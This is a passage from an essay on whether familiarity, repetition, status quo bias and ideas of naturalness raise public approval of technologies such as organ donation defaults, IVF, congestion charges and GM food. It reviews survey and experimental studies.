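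English surveys suggest that all three groups are large. Boadu, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour*, found that between 2018 and 2022, on average, only 58% of the public and 31% of people from ethnic minorities knew about the change in the law. Those averages include the two years before the law took effect, so awareness may have been higher afterwards. When they sorted respondents to one survey by attitude, 24% were supportive donors, 46% uncommitted, 22% unengaged and 9% unsupportive. An opt-out register would count nearly all of the uncommitted and unengaged as consenting.

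American survey answers suggest the same thing. In the United States, 37% say they would opt out if the country adopted presumed consent, but only about 2% had opted out in the European countries of the 2003 study. Americans may be more suspicious of government, and many who say they would opt out would never get round to it. But if even half of them meant it, an opt-out rate as low as Europe's would considerably understate how many people are unwilling to donate.

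Not everyone who opts out objects to donation, and some people who stay in may think it is wrong. Of the Americans who support donation, 36% would opt out of a presumed consent system, and so would 24% of those already registered as donors. These registered donors have agreed to give their organs, so they probably dislike the government presuming their consent.

UK politicians have justified opt-out laws by pointing out that 8 in 10 people say they would want to donate. *Presumed Dissent?* argues that this general willingness does not settle which organs a particular person would agree to give. Clear descriptions of how donation happens in hospital do not persuade everyone either. When Tan, Cruse and colleagues (2026) gave such descriptions to 505 people in the UK for *Willing to Donate?*, 73% were willing to donate in one of the scenarios.

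The English change of law also bears on whether a default can create approval. Support for donation was about 80% before the switch and stayed there afterwards, even though the law made millions of people presumed donors. Support was already high, and two or three years may be too short for people to get used to a new arrangement. Still, a default can evidently change people's recorded status much faster than their opinions.

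### The American withdrawals

Americans have approved of organ donation for decades, so it is a good test of whether bad news can still change settled opinion. If people approved only because they were used to donation, evidence of danger should have little effect on their approval as long as transplants continued.

In August 2026 the US government began to shut down Network for Hope, a nonprofit that coordinates organ donation in Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states. According to Neergaard's Associated Press report, *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026), officials accused the group of continuing with plans to recover organs from patients who unexpectedly showed signs of life. In the best-known case, from 2021, its predecessor allegedly pressed a hospital to go ahead with organ recovery although the patient, who survived, seemed to be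 waking from a drug overdose. Federal investigators found 28 potential donors who may still have been alive when the process began, according to *Still Alive?* (2026), a report from the Texas radio station WBAP. Network for Hope disputes the government's findings and plans to appeal.

Neergaard reports a nationwide spike in people revoking their registrations when the cases first made headlines. Donors rarely do this. In Kessler and Roth's experiment, fewer than 1% of registered donors removed themselves even when researchers offered them the chance. People who had left their status alone for years now took the trouble to change it, so their consent was not just inertia.

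Their response was also relevant to the news. A registered donor depends on doctors and coordinators to stop if there is any hope of recovery, and the allegations suggested that some coordinators had not. The fear was not new. In the 2025 survey, 16% of people who were willing to donate but had not registered said they worried that doctors would not treat them if they were in serious medical need.

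Other research suggests that the prospect of recovery matters more to people than the exact definition of death. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes a 2015 survey of 1,096 Americans about a patient in an irreversible coma. Respondents were told plainly that removing the organs would cause the patient's death, yet 71% thought such donations should be legal. Many Americans can apparently accept a donor who is not yet dead, provided that the patient has no chance of waking, which is not true of a man who is already waking up.

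The withdrawals may still have been out of proportion to the evidence. Network for Hope is one of about 55 such organizations, the disputed operations never took place, and only a hospital doctor can declare a patient dead. A donor in a distant state learned little about their local system from a case in Kentucky, unless it suggested that oversight was weak everywhere. The fear of being cut open alive is also vivid enough to make people leave a registry without thinking much about how likely that is.

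People who withdrew may still accept organ donation and have decided only that they could not trust the organizations that carry it out. Among Americans who support donation, 62% trust the health care system most or almost all of the time, compared with 38% of those who oppose it, so a lasting loss of trust might eventually weaken approval. The latest national survey ended in February 2025, too early to show how the public reacted to the government's action. Many of those who withdrew because of the evidence should return once independent checks show that the failures have stopped, while those who withdrew out of fright may return as news coverage fades, whether or not anything has improved.

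## Experiments on repeated exposure and moral judgment

Experimenters can show people something repeatedly without giving them new information about it. With polls and changes in the law, it is hard to separate the effect of contact with a technology from the effect of news about it. Psychologists have run repetition experiments since the 1960s, at first to test whether repetition makes people like things more, and more recently whether it makes wrongdoing seem less wrong.

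### The mere exposure effect

In early 1967 a student at Oregon State University attended a class for two months inside a big black bag, with only bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious and finally friendly. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, began with this news story and proposed that repeated exposure alone is enough to improve someone's attitude towards a thing. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person can perceive the thing. The students had more than mere exposure, because they also learned that the person in the bag was harmless.

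Zajonc first asked 100 college students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites stood for the more desirable thing. In all but 28 pairs, the word most students preferred was also the more common one in print. But people may write more about things they like, so he also ran experiments in which he showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of men's faces, some once and others up to 25 times. People rated the items more favourably the more often they had seen them. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* notes that the first few exposures make the most difference. Fortin and Abele looked for this effect in attitudes to infertility treatment.

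The most widely accepted explanation is that people find a familiar item easier to take in and mistake this ease for liking. If so, the effect should be stronger when people don't notice the repetition, because they then can't attribute the ease to it. The evidence on this is mixed. In a 1989 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), Robert Bornstein concluded that awareness weakens the effect. But in an experiment described in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, when people could not consciously see the repeated faces, they did not come to find them more pleasant. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* describes six experiments in which liking grew more when people also rehearsed the repeated items in their heads, which the ease explanation does not cover. A rival explanation is that people are wary of anything new and relax once repeated contact has brought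 no harm, which would be closer to learning from experience than to a mistake.

Bornstein found that boredom limits how much liking rises with repeated exposure. In 2017, Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with exposure and then declines for things people saw, but not for things they heard. According to *Headlines win elections*, about 10 presentations are usually enough for a reliable effect, while 30 or more can reverse it for some kinds of stimulus. These are mostly repetitions within a short period, so we may learn little from them about something that people encounter occasionally over decades.

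Another limit, which matters more for technologies that people find repellent, is that most of these experiments used neutral things. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones came to smell better. By contrast, in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, angry faces that people could consciously see did become more pleasant with repetition, though less so than neutral ones. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that found no effect for faces. The mere exposure effect therefore gives only weak support to the idea that people will come to like what first repelled them.

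### Liking and moral approval

Even when repetition makes people like something, they may not approve of it morally. Jarudi, Kreps and Bloom (2008), in *Is a Refrigerator Good or Evil?*, compared liking with moral judgment. They asked 74 people at Yale University and New York's Grand Central station to rate how morally good or bad 70 things were, from chairs to heroin, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, with 114 people, one group answered the same question and another rated how much they liked each thing.

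Ordinary objects such as desks averaged 4.9 on the moral scale, where 4 was neutral. Jarudi and colleagues suggest that this could be a moral version of the mere exposure effect. Moral ratings of the 70 things had a correlation of 0.85 with liking ratings, but older people and conservatives gave the objects higher moral ratings without liking them any more than other people did. If a lifetime of contact had raised the moral ratings by making people fond of the objects, older people should have liked them more too.

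People's ranking of the items also fits exposure badly. They rated cigarettes second worst of the 70, after heroin and worse than assault rifles, although cigarettes were far more familiar. The four best were child car seats, life vests, smoke detectors and vaccines, which most people see less often than chairs. Birth control pills came near the middle, between desks and mobile phones. "Smart pills" that raise intelligence came eighth from the bottom, one place above caffeine pills, which people could buy in any pharmacy. The ratings seem mostly to follow how much good or harm people think a thing does, an explanation that Jarudi and colleagues also consider.

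The study is limited because it did not measure how often participants had encountered each item. Calling a refrigerator morally good is also an odd judgment, different from saying that it is acceptable to use one.

### Repeated descriptions of wrongdoing

Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, tested moral judgment more directly. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, people read about misdeeds such as sharing fake news, business wrongdoing and everyday offences, and later rated them alongside misdeeds they had not read about before. They rated the ones they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment. In the two experiments that used headlines about companies, the difference was about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

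In those experiments, only minutes passed between one reading and the next. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (2023), Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary life. They texted five headlines a day to 607 American adults for 15 days. To get participants to read the headlines, the researchers paid them to reply to each text with a rating of how interesting it was. The headlines described corporate misconduct, such as a flight attendant slapping a baby for crying. On day 16, participants rated eight false headlines they had received between one and 15 times, and eight they had never seen. The effect still occurred, but was about half as large as in the laboratory.

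In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) ran five experiments with 3,939 people to study how they respond to hearing about a scandal from several sources. In two experiments reported in the article's online supplement, people condemned a company's wrongdoing less when headlines about it were repeated. Each repetition came from a different news outlet in one experiment and was shared by a different social media user in the other.

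*True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team in Italy, reports a similar shift. The team asked 90 Americans how wrong it is to judge individuals by flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that Italians are family-oriented. Participants had seen half of the stereotypes shortly before, for two seconds each.

| Study | Earlier encounters | Average wrongness if new | Average wrongness if repeated | Fall |
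|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillai and colleagues | 1 to 15 texts over 15 days | 80.85 | 79.40 | 1.4 |
| Brady and Effron, different news outlets | 2 | 70.52 | 68.65 | 1.9 |
| Brady and Effron, different social media users | 2 | 75.67 | 72.58 | 3.1 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues | 1 | 44.20 | 42.10 | 2.1 |

The stereotypes are useful because the other misdeeds were so bad that people may have had little room to change their minds about them. Relying on a flattering stereotype is much more debatable, and its ratings were near the middle of the scale, where ratings of a controversial technology might also be. Repetition still lowered those ratings by only about 2 points. But the sample was small and people had only a single brief exposure, so a somewhat larger effect would not be surprising.

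More repetition lowers condemnation further, but each additional encounter has a smaller effect. Effron found no clear difference between reading about a misdeed twice and reading about it six times. Pillai and colleagues later tested a wider range of repetitions and found that each doubling of the number of encounters lowered the rating by about half a point, so it was about 2 points lower at the sixteenth encounter than at the first.

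### Does fading anger explain the effect?

Effron proposes that people judge a misdeed partly by how angry it makes them, and that their anger weakens each time they read about it. Pillai and colleagues also asked participants how angry each headline made them and how unusual the behaviour seemed. Repeated headlines made people less angry. In a statistical analysis, weaker anger accounted for about 1 point of the 1.4-point fall, and seeing the behaviour as less unusual accounted for about a quarter of a point. But participants gave all these ratings in the same survey, so the analysis can't rule out that some felt less angry because they already thought the act less wrong.

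Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Effron told some people to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion. The moral repetition effect disappeared among them. This suggests that repetition weakens a gut reaction without changing people's reasons for condemning the act. The experiment does not isolate the role of anger, however, because people who are trying to reason carefully may also ignore a vague sense that the behaviour is common.

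Repetition can also dull people's emotions without changing their moral judgment, as it did in an experiment where Brady and Effron told people that each repeated misdeed had drawn over a million negative reactions online. People condemned these misdeeds as much as new ones. Brady and Effron think that people took the outrage as a sign that the act was notorious, which offset their weaker emotions. Other results in the supplement fit this explanation, but only weakly. Repetition had a slightly smaller effect when each report came from a new source, which suggests notoriety, than in Effron's earlier experiments, where the reports didn't indicate how many people had shared them.

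News about a controversial technology usually includes other people's reactions. Someone who reads every few months about the outcry over human cloning may feel less shocked each time but still be reminded that most people reject it. This might be one reason acceptance of human cloning in Gallup's polls is barely higher now than in 2001. When most of the people quoted approve, as in later coverage of IVF, weaker feelings and the wish to conform would presumably both increase acceptance. None of these experiments combined repeated exposure with other people's approval.

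Repetition also makes claims seem truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect. All the headlines that participants rated in the texting experiment were false, but people found the repeated ones more credible than the new ones (51 against 47 on a scale from 0 to 100). So doubt about the reports does not explain why they condemned the repeated misdeeds less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants and confirms that the effect exists but is small.

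For technologies, the illusory truth effect could matter more than fading anger. Someone who keeps hearing that IVF is safe may come to believe it without learning anything about the evidence, and may then approve of IVF because they think it is safe. They would have a reason for their approval, and a good one if the claim is true, but they would have believed the claim just as readily if it were false. The effect does not inherently favour acceptance, since warnings that IVF harms children would also seem truer with repetition.

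### How much of a rise in approval could repetition explain?

These experiments differ from the history of IVF and the pill in several ways. After 15 texts, participants still thought the misdeeds were clearly wrong. The misdeeds also had victims and no obvious benefit, whereas IVF gives people children. Anger was the main emotion researchers measured, but critics of new reproductive technologies more often talk about disgust, which may fade at a different rate. Participants only read about the misdeeds, and the longest experiment lasted about two weeks. Living near an IVF clinic for twenty years, or having a nephew who was conceived there, might change people's views far more than reading a headline does.

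With those reservations, we can roughly estimate how many people would switch from disapproval to approval in a poll if everyone's judgment softened slightly. Suppose people rate the wrongness of a technology from 0 to 100, about half of them disapprove, and their ratings form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 28 points, about as spread out as the ratings of a single headline in Brady and Effron's supplement. If repetition lowers everyone's rating by 2 points, about 3 people in every 100 will switch. For approval to rise from 40% to 60%, ratings would have to fall by about 14 points.

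More encounters would not easily close that gap. Someone who reads about a technology once a week for twenty years will encounter it about 1,000 times. If the pattern that Pillai and colleagues found continued that far, that person's rating would fall by 5 to 6 points, and public approval would rise by about 8 points. This estimate is generous because it extends a curve that the researchers measured only up to 16 encounters. Lowering ratings by 14 points in the same way would take about 50 million encounters per person.

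The kind of repetition psychologists have tested could plausibly account for about 3 points of a 20-point rise in approval, and perhaps 8 at most. The share would be larger if many people were close to the line between disapproval and approval, as those who were unsure about IVF in 1978 may have been. It would be smaller if people thought carefully before answering, since Effron found that judging by reason removes the effect. If familiarity produced most of such a rise, it must have worked mainly in ways these experiments did not test, possibly through personal contact with children conceived through IVF or through existence bias, which does not depend on repeated contact.

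## Status quo bias and approval that begins when a change takes effect

Status quo bias could raise approval of a technology much faster than repeated exposure does. If the bias is strong enough to win people over, approval should rise as soon as a change takes effect, before anyone can know its results.

### Sticking with what is already there

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a set of imaginary decisions. In one, the student had received an inheritance from a great-uncle and had to choose between four investments. Some students read that the inheritance was in cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing.

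| Investment | Chosen when already in the portfolio | Chosen when no option was in place | Chosen when another option was in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Each investment was most popular when the student already owned it. Only the result for municipal bonds is statistically clear by itself, but most of the other decisions showed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the decisions and estimated that an option got 0.83 times its neutral share of the choices when another option was the status quo. Being the status quo itself added 17 percentage points to that reduced share. An option that half the students would choose on neutral terms would therefore get about 41% when another option was the status quo and 59% when it was the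 status quo.

If people judged technologies in the same way, one that 40% would favour on neutral terms would have 33% support as a proposal and 50% once it existed. That 17-point difference would account for most of a 20-point rise, whereas the effect in the repetition experiments could plausibly account for about 3 points. The comparison is loose, because the students were choosing investments and car colours, not judging right and wrong. The basic effect seems real, though. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the decisions with new participants and found the bias in all but the choice of car colour.

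Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but only about 3% did. In 1986, among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the old Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of recent enrollees, who were choosing for the first time. Staying was probably sensible for some, since changing plans could mean losing a trusted doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that let people keep their doctors, hundreds moved to it. Preferring what exists is not always a bias, because people usually know more about it than about the alternatives. In the imaginary decisions, students were told no more about the existing option than about the others, so those results are better evidence of bias.

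### Existence, age and commonness

Status quo bias in choices could come from a dislike of losing things. The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall proposed a simpler explanation, that people assume existing things are good (existence bias) and long-established things are even better (longevity bias). *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes five studies of longevity. In the first, students rated two possible degree requirements more favourably the longer they believed each had been in force. In the second, people thought better of acupuncture when they read that it was older, which is reasonable if they assumed that useless treatments die out. People also found a painting and an oak tree more attractive when they believed these were older, though that reasoning applies less well to them. Finally, participants tasted the same chocolate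 after hearing that the brand had been on sale for either 3 or 73 years. Those who heard 73 liked it more, and nobody mentioned the brand's age as a reason.

Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, found a similar effect for technologies in four studies with 2,454 American adults. In the first, they described unfamiliar technologies and varied the stated date of invention. People rated a technology more favourably if they believed it was invented before they were born. They can't have been used to it already, but they may have assumed that an older technology had been better tested. In the other three studies, a person's age when a real technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. This could be one reason younger generations start out more accepting.

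Not everyone shares these biases. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change seemed to favour common or long-standing things, while people who accept change rated the same things lower. A reanalysis of earlier American data found that the more Republican participants favoured a long-standing practice. The two tendencies could largely cancel out across a whole population. But the people who first object to a new technology are probably more often those who resist change, so the bias would affect the people whose minds had to change for approval to rise. Those who welcome change may lose interest in a technology once it is old without condemning it.

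Moral judgments also respond to how common a behaviour is. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) tested this in nine experiments. Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) explains that participants watched a game in which each player received money and could keep it or invest it for the whole group's benefit. Participants judged both selfish and generous choices to be more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made them. They also became less willing to pay to punish selfishness when it was common. The exploitation of anyone who contributes in a selfish group is a good reason to excuse selfishness there, but it does not explain why generosity also seemed more moral when it was common. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues,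 2024) likewise found, across six studies with 2,671 people, that learning how common a behaviour is changes moral beliefs about it.

Surveys show the same link outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes, for how frequent and how justified they are. People tended to find a behaviour more justified the more frequent they thought it was. The link was stronger among less religious people, which may help explain why American churchgoers remain less accepting of IVF however common it becomes. But the survey can't show whether the approval or the perceived frequency came first, since people who approve of casual sex may know more people who have it.

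Widespread use explains the acceptance of contraception better than the acceptance of IVF, which most people never use. Smoking may also have declined faster once smokers were a minority, because not smoking had become more common.

### Three changes with a known starting date

Suppose a city's ban takes effect on Monday, and approval of it rises between Sunday and Tuesday. People who follow the news already knew on Sunday what the ban said and that it was coming. By Tuesday there is still no evidence that it works, and people have not had time to get used to it. The psychologist Kristin Laurin thinks they are rationalizing, which means looking for the good in something they are now stuck with so that they feel better about it. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018), she studied three real changes of this kind.

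The first was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban began and 50 the following week. The second group thought it less inconvenient and less of an infringement of people's rights. They could have learned within a few days that a refillable bottle is no trouble, but they would have learned little about rights. The result is weak, however, because she recruited two small samples of different people through Facebook advertisements.

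Laurin's second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. The smokers reported how much of their smoking they did in those places, then answered again either just before or just after the ban began. Those who answered again before the ban gave much the same figures both times, but those who answered after it began remembered smoking less in the banned places than they had originally reported, which made the ban seem less of a loss. Learning that the ban had led to cleaner air or busy restaurants could not have changed how much they had smoked there in the past. But they may simply have confused their new habits with their old ones, and misremembering how much they smoked does not show that they approved of the ban.

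In the third and strongest study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, again a week before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and again just after it. Their attitudes towards him became more favourable once he was in office. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate or disliked his performance at the inauguration. His presidency also felt more real to participants, which seemed to explain the change. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* adds that attitudes improved whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him.

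That last check depends on people noticing what influenced them, and they often don't. The study also can't show how long the improvement lasted, and it measured opinions of a politician rather than a technology. Still, a reaction that appears within days, even among people unimpressed by what they had just seen, is hard to explain as learning.

People seem to rationalize a change only when they think it is unavoidable. *Reactance versus rationalization* describes two studies in which people viewed restrictions more favourably when these were certain to take effect, but less favourably when the same restrictions were not certain.

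### Congestion charges

Some cities charge drivers to enter the centre at busy times. People feel the effects of these charges within weeks, so a rise in approval could come from learning as well as from rationalization. Researchers have tried to measure both.

Stockholm introduced congestion charges in January 2006, as a trial that the small Green party had demanded in return for supporting the national government. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, reports that opposition to the charges grew between the decision and the start, when about two-thirds of the public opposed them. After the charges began, traffic across the boundary of the charging zone fell by 22% and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. In a referendum that September, 53% voted to keep the charges. By 2011 support was about 70%, and no party wanted to abolish them.

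Eliasson doubts that people in Stockholm came to support the congestion charges mainly because they saw them work. He compared six surveys from 2004 to 2011 and found that in any given year, people were more favourable if they paid little or believed the charges were effective. But beliefs about effectiveness changed little over the period, while support rose in every group. Such stable beliefs may explain who supported the charges, but not why support grew. Eliasson suggests that the public came to see the charges differently, much as people react differently to an "environmental charge" and a "road toll". If so, people came to understand the survey question differently.

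Most people also seem not to have noticed that they had changed. Respondents' own later accounts left out more than half of the shift in attitudes and about three-quarters of the reduction in car trips. This is a reason to be cautious about Laurin's check on learning, and about any study that asks people why they changed their minds.

Attitudes also improved in Gothenburg after congestion charges began there in January 2013, according to *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016). An earlier version of the study (2014) named status quo bias as the dominant reason. None of the change came from benefits that were larger than people had expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) compared four cities and also concluded that people tend to support whatever situation they are in. It reached this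 conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, so influences it did not measure, such as friendlier news coverage, could account for part of the effect. In Stockholm, the share of newspaper articles favourable to the charges rose from 3% to 42% once the trial had begun.

*The Stockholm congestion charges*, a review of the first five years, concludes that public support still rested partly on real and perceived effects on traffic. Residents might have turned against the charges if the roads had stayed congested, even if good results did little to raise support by changing what people believed. But beliefs about the results are not independent of support. Maria Börjesson told KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, that people who like the charges become more likely to believe they work, and vice versa.

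Support fell after Sweden revised the Stockholm charges, according to slides from the International Transport Forum. Status quo bias would lead people to defend the existing charge and resist a new one, but drivers who now had to pay more also had a financial reason to object.

When New York planned to start its congestion charge in 2021, the Association for Psychological Science predicted that drivers there would come to see it at least slightly more favourably. The charge did not start until January 2025. It is a useful test because it affects people very unequally. If learning drives opinion, support should rise among people whose journeys have become faster, fall among those whose journeys have become slower, and change less among everyone else. If status quo bias drives opinion, support should grow about as much among people who never travel into the charging zone as among those who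 do, and most of the growth should come early.

### How far policies can stand in for technologies

A new law takes effect on a particular day and applies to everyone, whereas most technologies spread gradually and people who dislike them can usually avoid using them. Someone who objects to IVF can decline it, so they have less need to rationalize it than an Ontario smoker has to rationalize a smoking ban. They still have to live in a society that allows IVF, which may be enough to produce a weaker effect.

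A court decision that permits a medical procedure is a closer comparison. The Association for Psychological Science notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion, and that legalizing same-sex marriage changed attitudes less. However, people could have learned a good deal in that year, and supporting legal abortion is different from thinking abortion is morally acceptable.

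The history of reproductive and transplant technology shows little sign of a lasting jump in approval when a change takes effect. Support for organ donation did not rise when England made most adults donors by default, and average Australian approval of IVF was no higher in the years after the first national poll. Approval of IVF may have jumped when the first babies were born, before the polls began. Status quo bias could still help explain why so few people want to take away a technology already in use.

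### The reversal test

Status quo bias can also make people reject a new technology that they would not object to if it already existed. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect this. They count a preference for the status quo as a bias only if it is unjustified, so their test lets people justify their preference.

The test applies to anything that can go up or down, such as intelligence, height or length of life. Suppose doctors could safely edit embryos to make children somewhat more intelligent, but someone thinks the overall consequences would be bad, perhaps because people would become more competitive or invent worse weapons. We then ask whether it would be good to make children somewhat less intelligent. Almost everyone says no. But if more intelligence and less intelligence would both be worse, the present level must be better than the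 levels near it, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the objector needs to explain why the present level is so good. If the objector can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

People do hold such pairs of views. In a report with a foreword by Kass, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less to us. The Council added that it would not want to shorten the present lifespan but did not think it ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council then dropped the subject.

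Bostrom and Ord think the challenge can't be met for intelligence by arguing that evolution has already produced the right balance, though that argument works well for the size of the heart relative to the body. Modern life demands far more abstract thought than life on the savanna did, and some of the old disadvantages of a larger brain have shrunk now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Some useful combinations of genes may never have evolved. Natural selection also favours traits that help people reproduce, which are not always the traits that make their lives go well.

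Another answer is that change itself is costly. The United States still uses miles and pounds because switching to the metric system would be expensive, though few doubt that the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument in some cases, such as making everyone four inches taller, which would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. But they reply that if people became more intelligent, schools would have to adapt only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

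The objection from risk is harder to answer. Even if the present level is not ideal, we might not know what a change would do, and the worst outcomes could be very bad. Bostrom and Ord reply that the unknown outcomes include good ones. If our early ancestors had debated whether to become as clever as modern humans, they could not have foreseen music or medicine. Greater intelligence might also help people prevent pandemics and other disasters. But it might help someone cause them, too, and we can't use the reversal test to work out which effect would be larger. An objector who has thought about that question and expects more harm than good has given the kind of explanation the test requires, whether or not they are right.

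### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version to deal with these objections together. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would agree to use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, everyone will become more intelligent than before. Adding new poison to the water to prevent this seems absurd. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing people who had never been poisoned. So anyone who would use the therapy and then leave the water alone has a strong reason to think that enhancement would be good in the first place.

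The story works by separating two meanings of "the status quo": the present level of intelligence, which the therapy preserves, and the present course of events, which people preserve by leaving the water alone. Transition costs and the risks of a cleverer population are the same in the story as in real life, so someone who would leave the water alone has already judged those costs and risks worth accepting.

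Bostrom and Ord consider the reply that by the time the poison disappears, people would have got used to the therapy. They think any comfort this brought would be too small to matter. A stronger reply is that after years of use, people would know whether the therapy had side effects, whereas nobody knows this about a new therapy. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming from the start that the therapy is safe, but opponents of a real technology don't have to grant that. But the stronger reply doesn't cover the social effects of greater intelligence, which would be as untried in the story as they are now.

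Both tests are about consequences, so they do not address the objection that editing embryos is wrong in itself. They are also hard to apply to cloning or IVF, which a society either allows or forbids. Applying them would require a related question of degree, such as how much control parents should have over their children's traits. Some critics pass the test on that question. Bostrom and Ord note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to want parents to have less control than they already do.

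The reversal test applies to approval as well as opposition. A Stockholm resident who opposed any congestion charge in 2005 and now wants it neither higher nor lower should be able to explain why the city happened to choose the right amount.

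## Naturalness and objections to how a thing is made

Some people object to a technology because of how it makes something, regardless of the result. They often call it unnatural, the word Gallup offered to opponents of IVF in 1978. The reversal test doesn't apply to this objection, and good results should not weaken it. The best-studied case is genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. Americans have been eating GM food since the 1990s, and most still say they oppose it.

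### Tomato paste with the sugar taken out again

For *The Meaning of "Natural"* (2005), Paul Rozin asked students and people called for jury duty in Philadelphia to rate how natural things were before and after various changes. Inserting a gene from another species lowered the ratings most. Domestication lowered them much less, although it changes an animal's genes and appearance far more. In New Hope Network's interview *A cocker spaniel is 15% less natural than a wolf*, Rozin agreed that the title was about right. He concluded that people judge naturalness more by what has happened to a thing than by what it contains.

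A spaniel differs from a wolf in both respects, so Rozin (2006), in *Naturalness judgments by lay Americans*, designed a test to separate them. He asked people waiting at Philadelphia's main railway station to imagine tomato paste made only from crushed organic tomatoes, then the same paste with 1% beet sugar added, and then the paste with that sugar removed, leaving as much sugar as there was at the start. Participants rated how acceptable each version was and how natural it was, from 0 (a plastic toy car) to 100 (a tree on a mountain that no human has visited). Another group did the same for spring water with added minerals.

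| Rating out of 100 | Original | After the addition | After removing the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato paste, naturalness | 89.7 | 76.8 | 70.2 |
| Tomato paste, acceptability | 93.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 |
| Spring water, naturalness | 94.3 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| Spring water, acceptability | 90.8 | 85.7 | 82.9 |

The paste lost 13 points when sugar was added and nearly 7 more when it was removed. If people had judged by content, the last column would match the first. Participants had noticed the sugar, because when Rozin asked which of the three pastes was most different from the others, they most often chose the sweetened one.

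Acceptability fell less than naturalness, particularly for water, so something can seem much less natural without seeming unacceptable. What a thing contains also matters to some extent. People's ratings of modified foods can depend on how closely related the two species are.

Familiarity could explain part of Rozin's earlier result. Dogs have been around far longer than gene insertion, so people may call a spaniel natural because they are used to spaniels. But sweetened tomato paste is also familiar, and it still lost 13 points for naturalness.

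### Safety, health and "just better"

Rozin distinguishes two kinds of reason for preferring natural things. Instrumental reasons concern advantages, such as natural food being healthier or better for the environment. Ideational reasons are that natural things are morally or aesthetically better in themselves. Americans usually give instrumental reasons. In 2004 Rozin and his colleagues removed these reasons by telling people that the natural and artificial versions of a product were equally healthy, or even chemically identical. Most people who had preferred the natural version still did, and when challenged, many said that natural was "just better".

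However, people do not always believe what an experimenter stipulates. Scott and Rozin (2020), in *Actually, natural is neutral*, describe research in which people thought a natural vitamin was safer than a synthetic one, even though the two were described as chemically identical. Some people may doubt that such vitamins can be identical, which gives them an instrumental reason to prefer the natural one. Their distrust is understandable, since outside the laboratory the person vouching for a synthetic product is often selling it. Therefore, probably fewer people value naturalness for its own sake than still prefer the natural product after the stipulation.

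### Would opponents object whatever the benefits?

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed 859 American adults in 2013 and found that 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called those who agreed absolutists and concluded that many of them would not respond to evidence.

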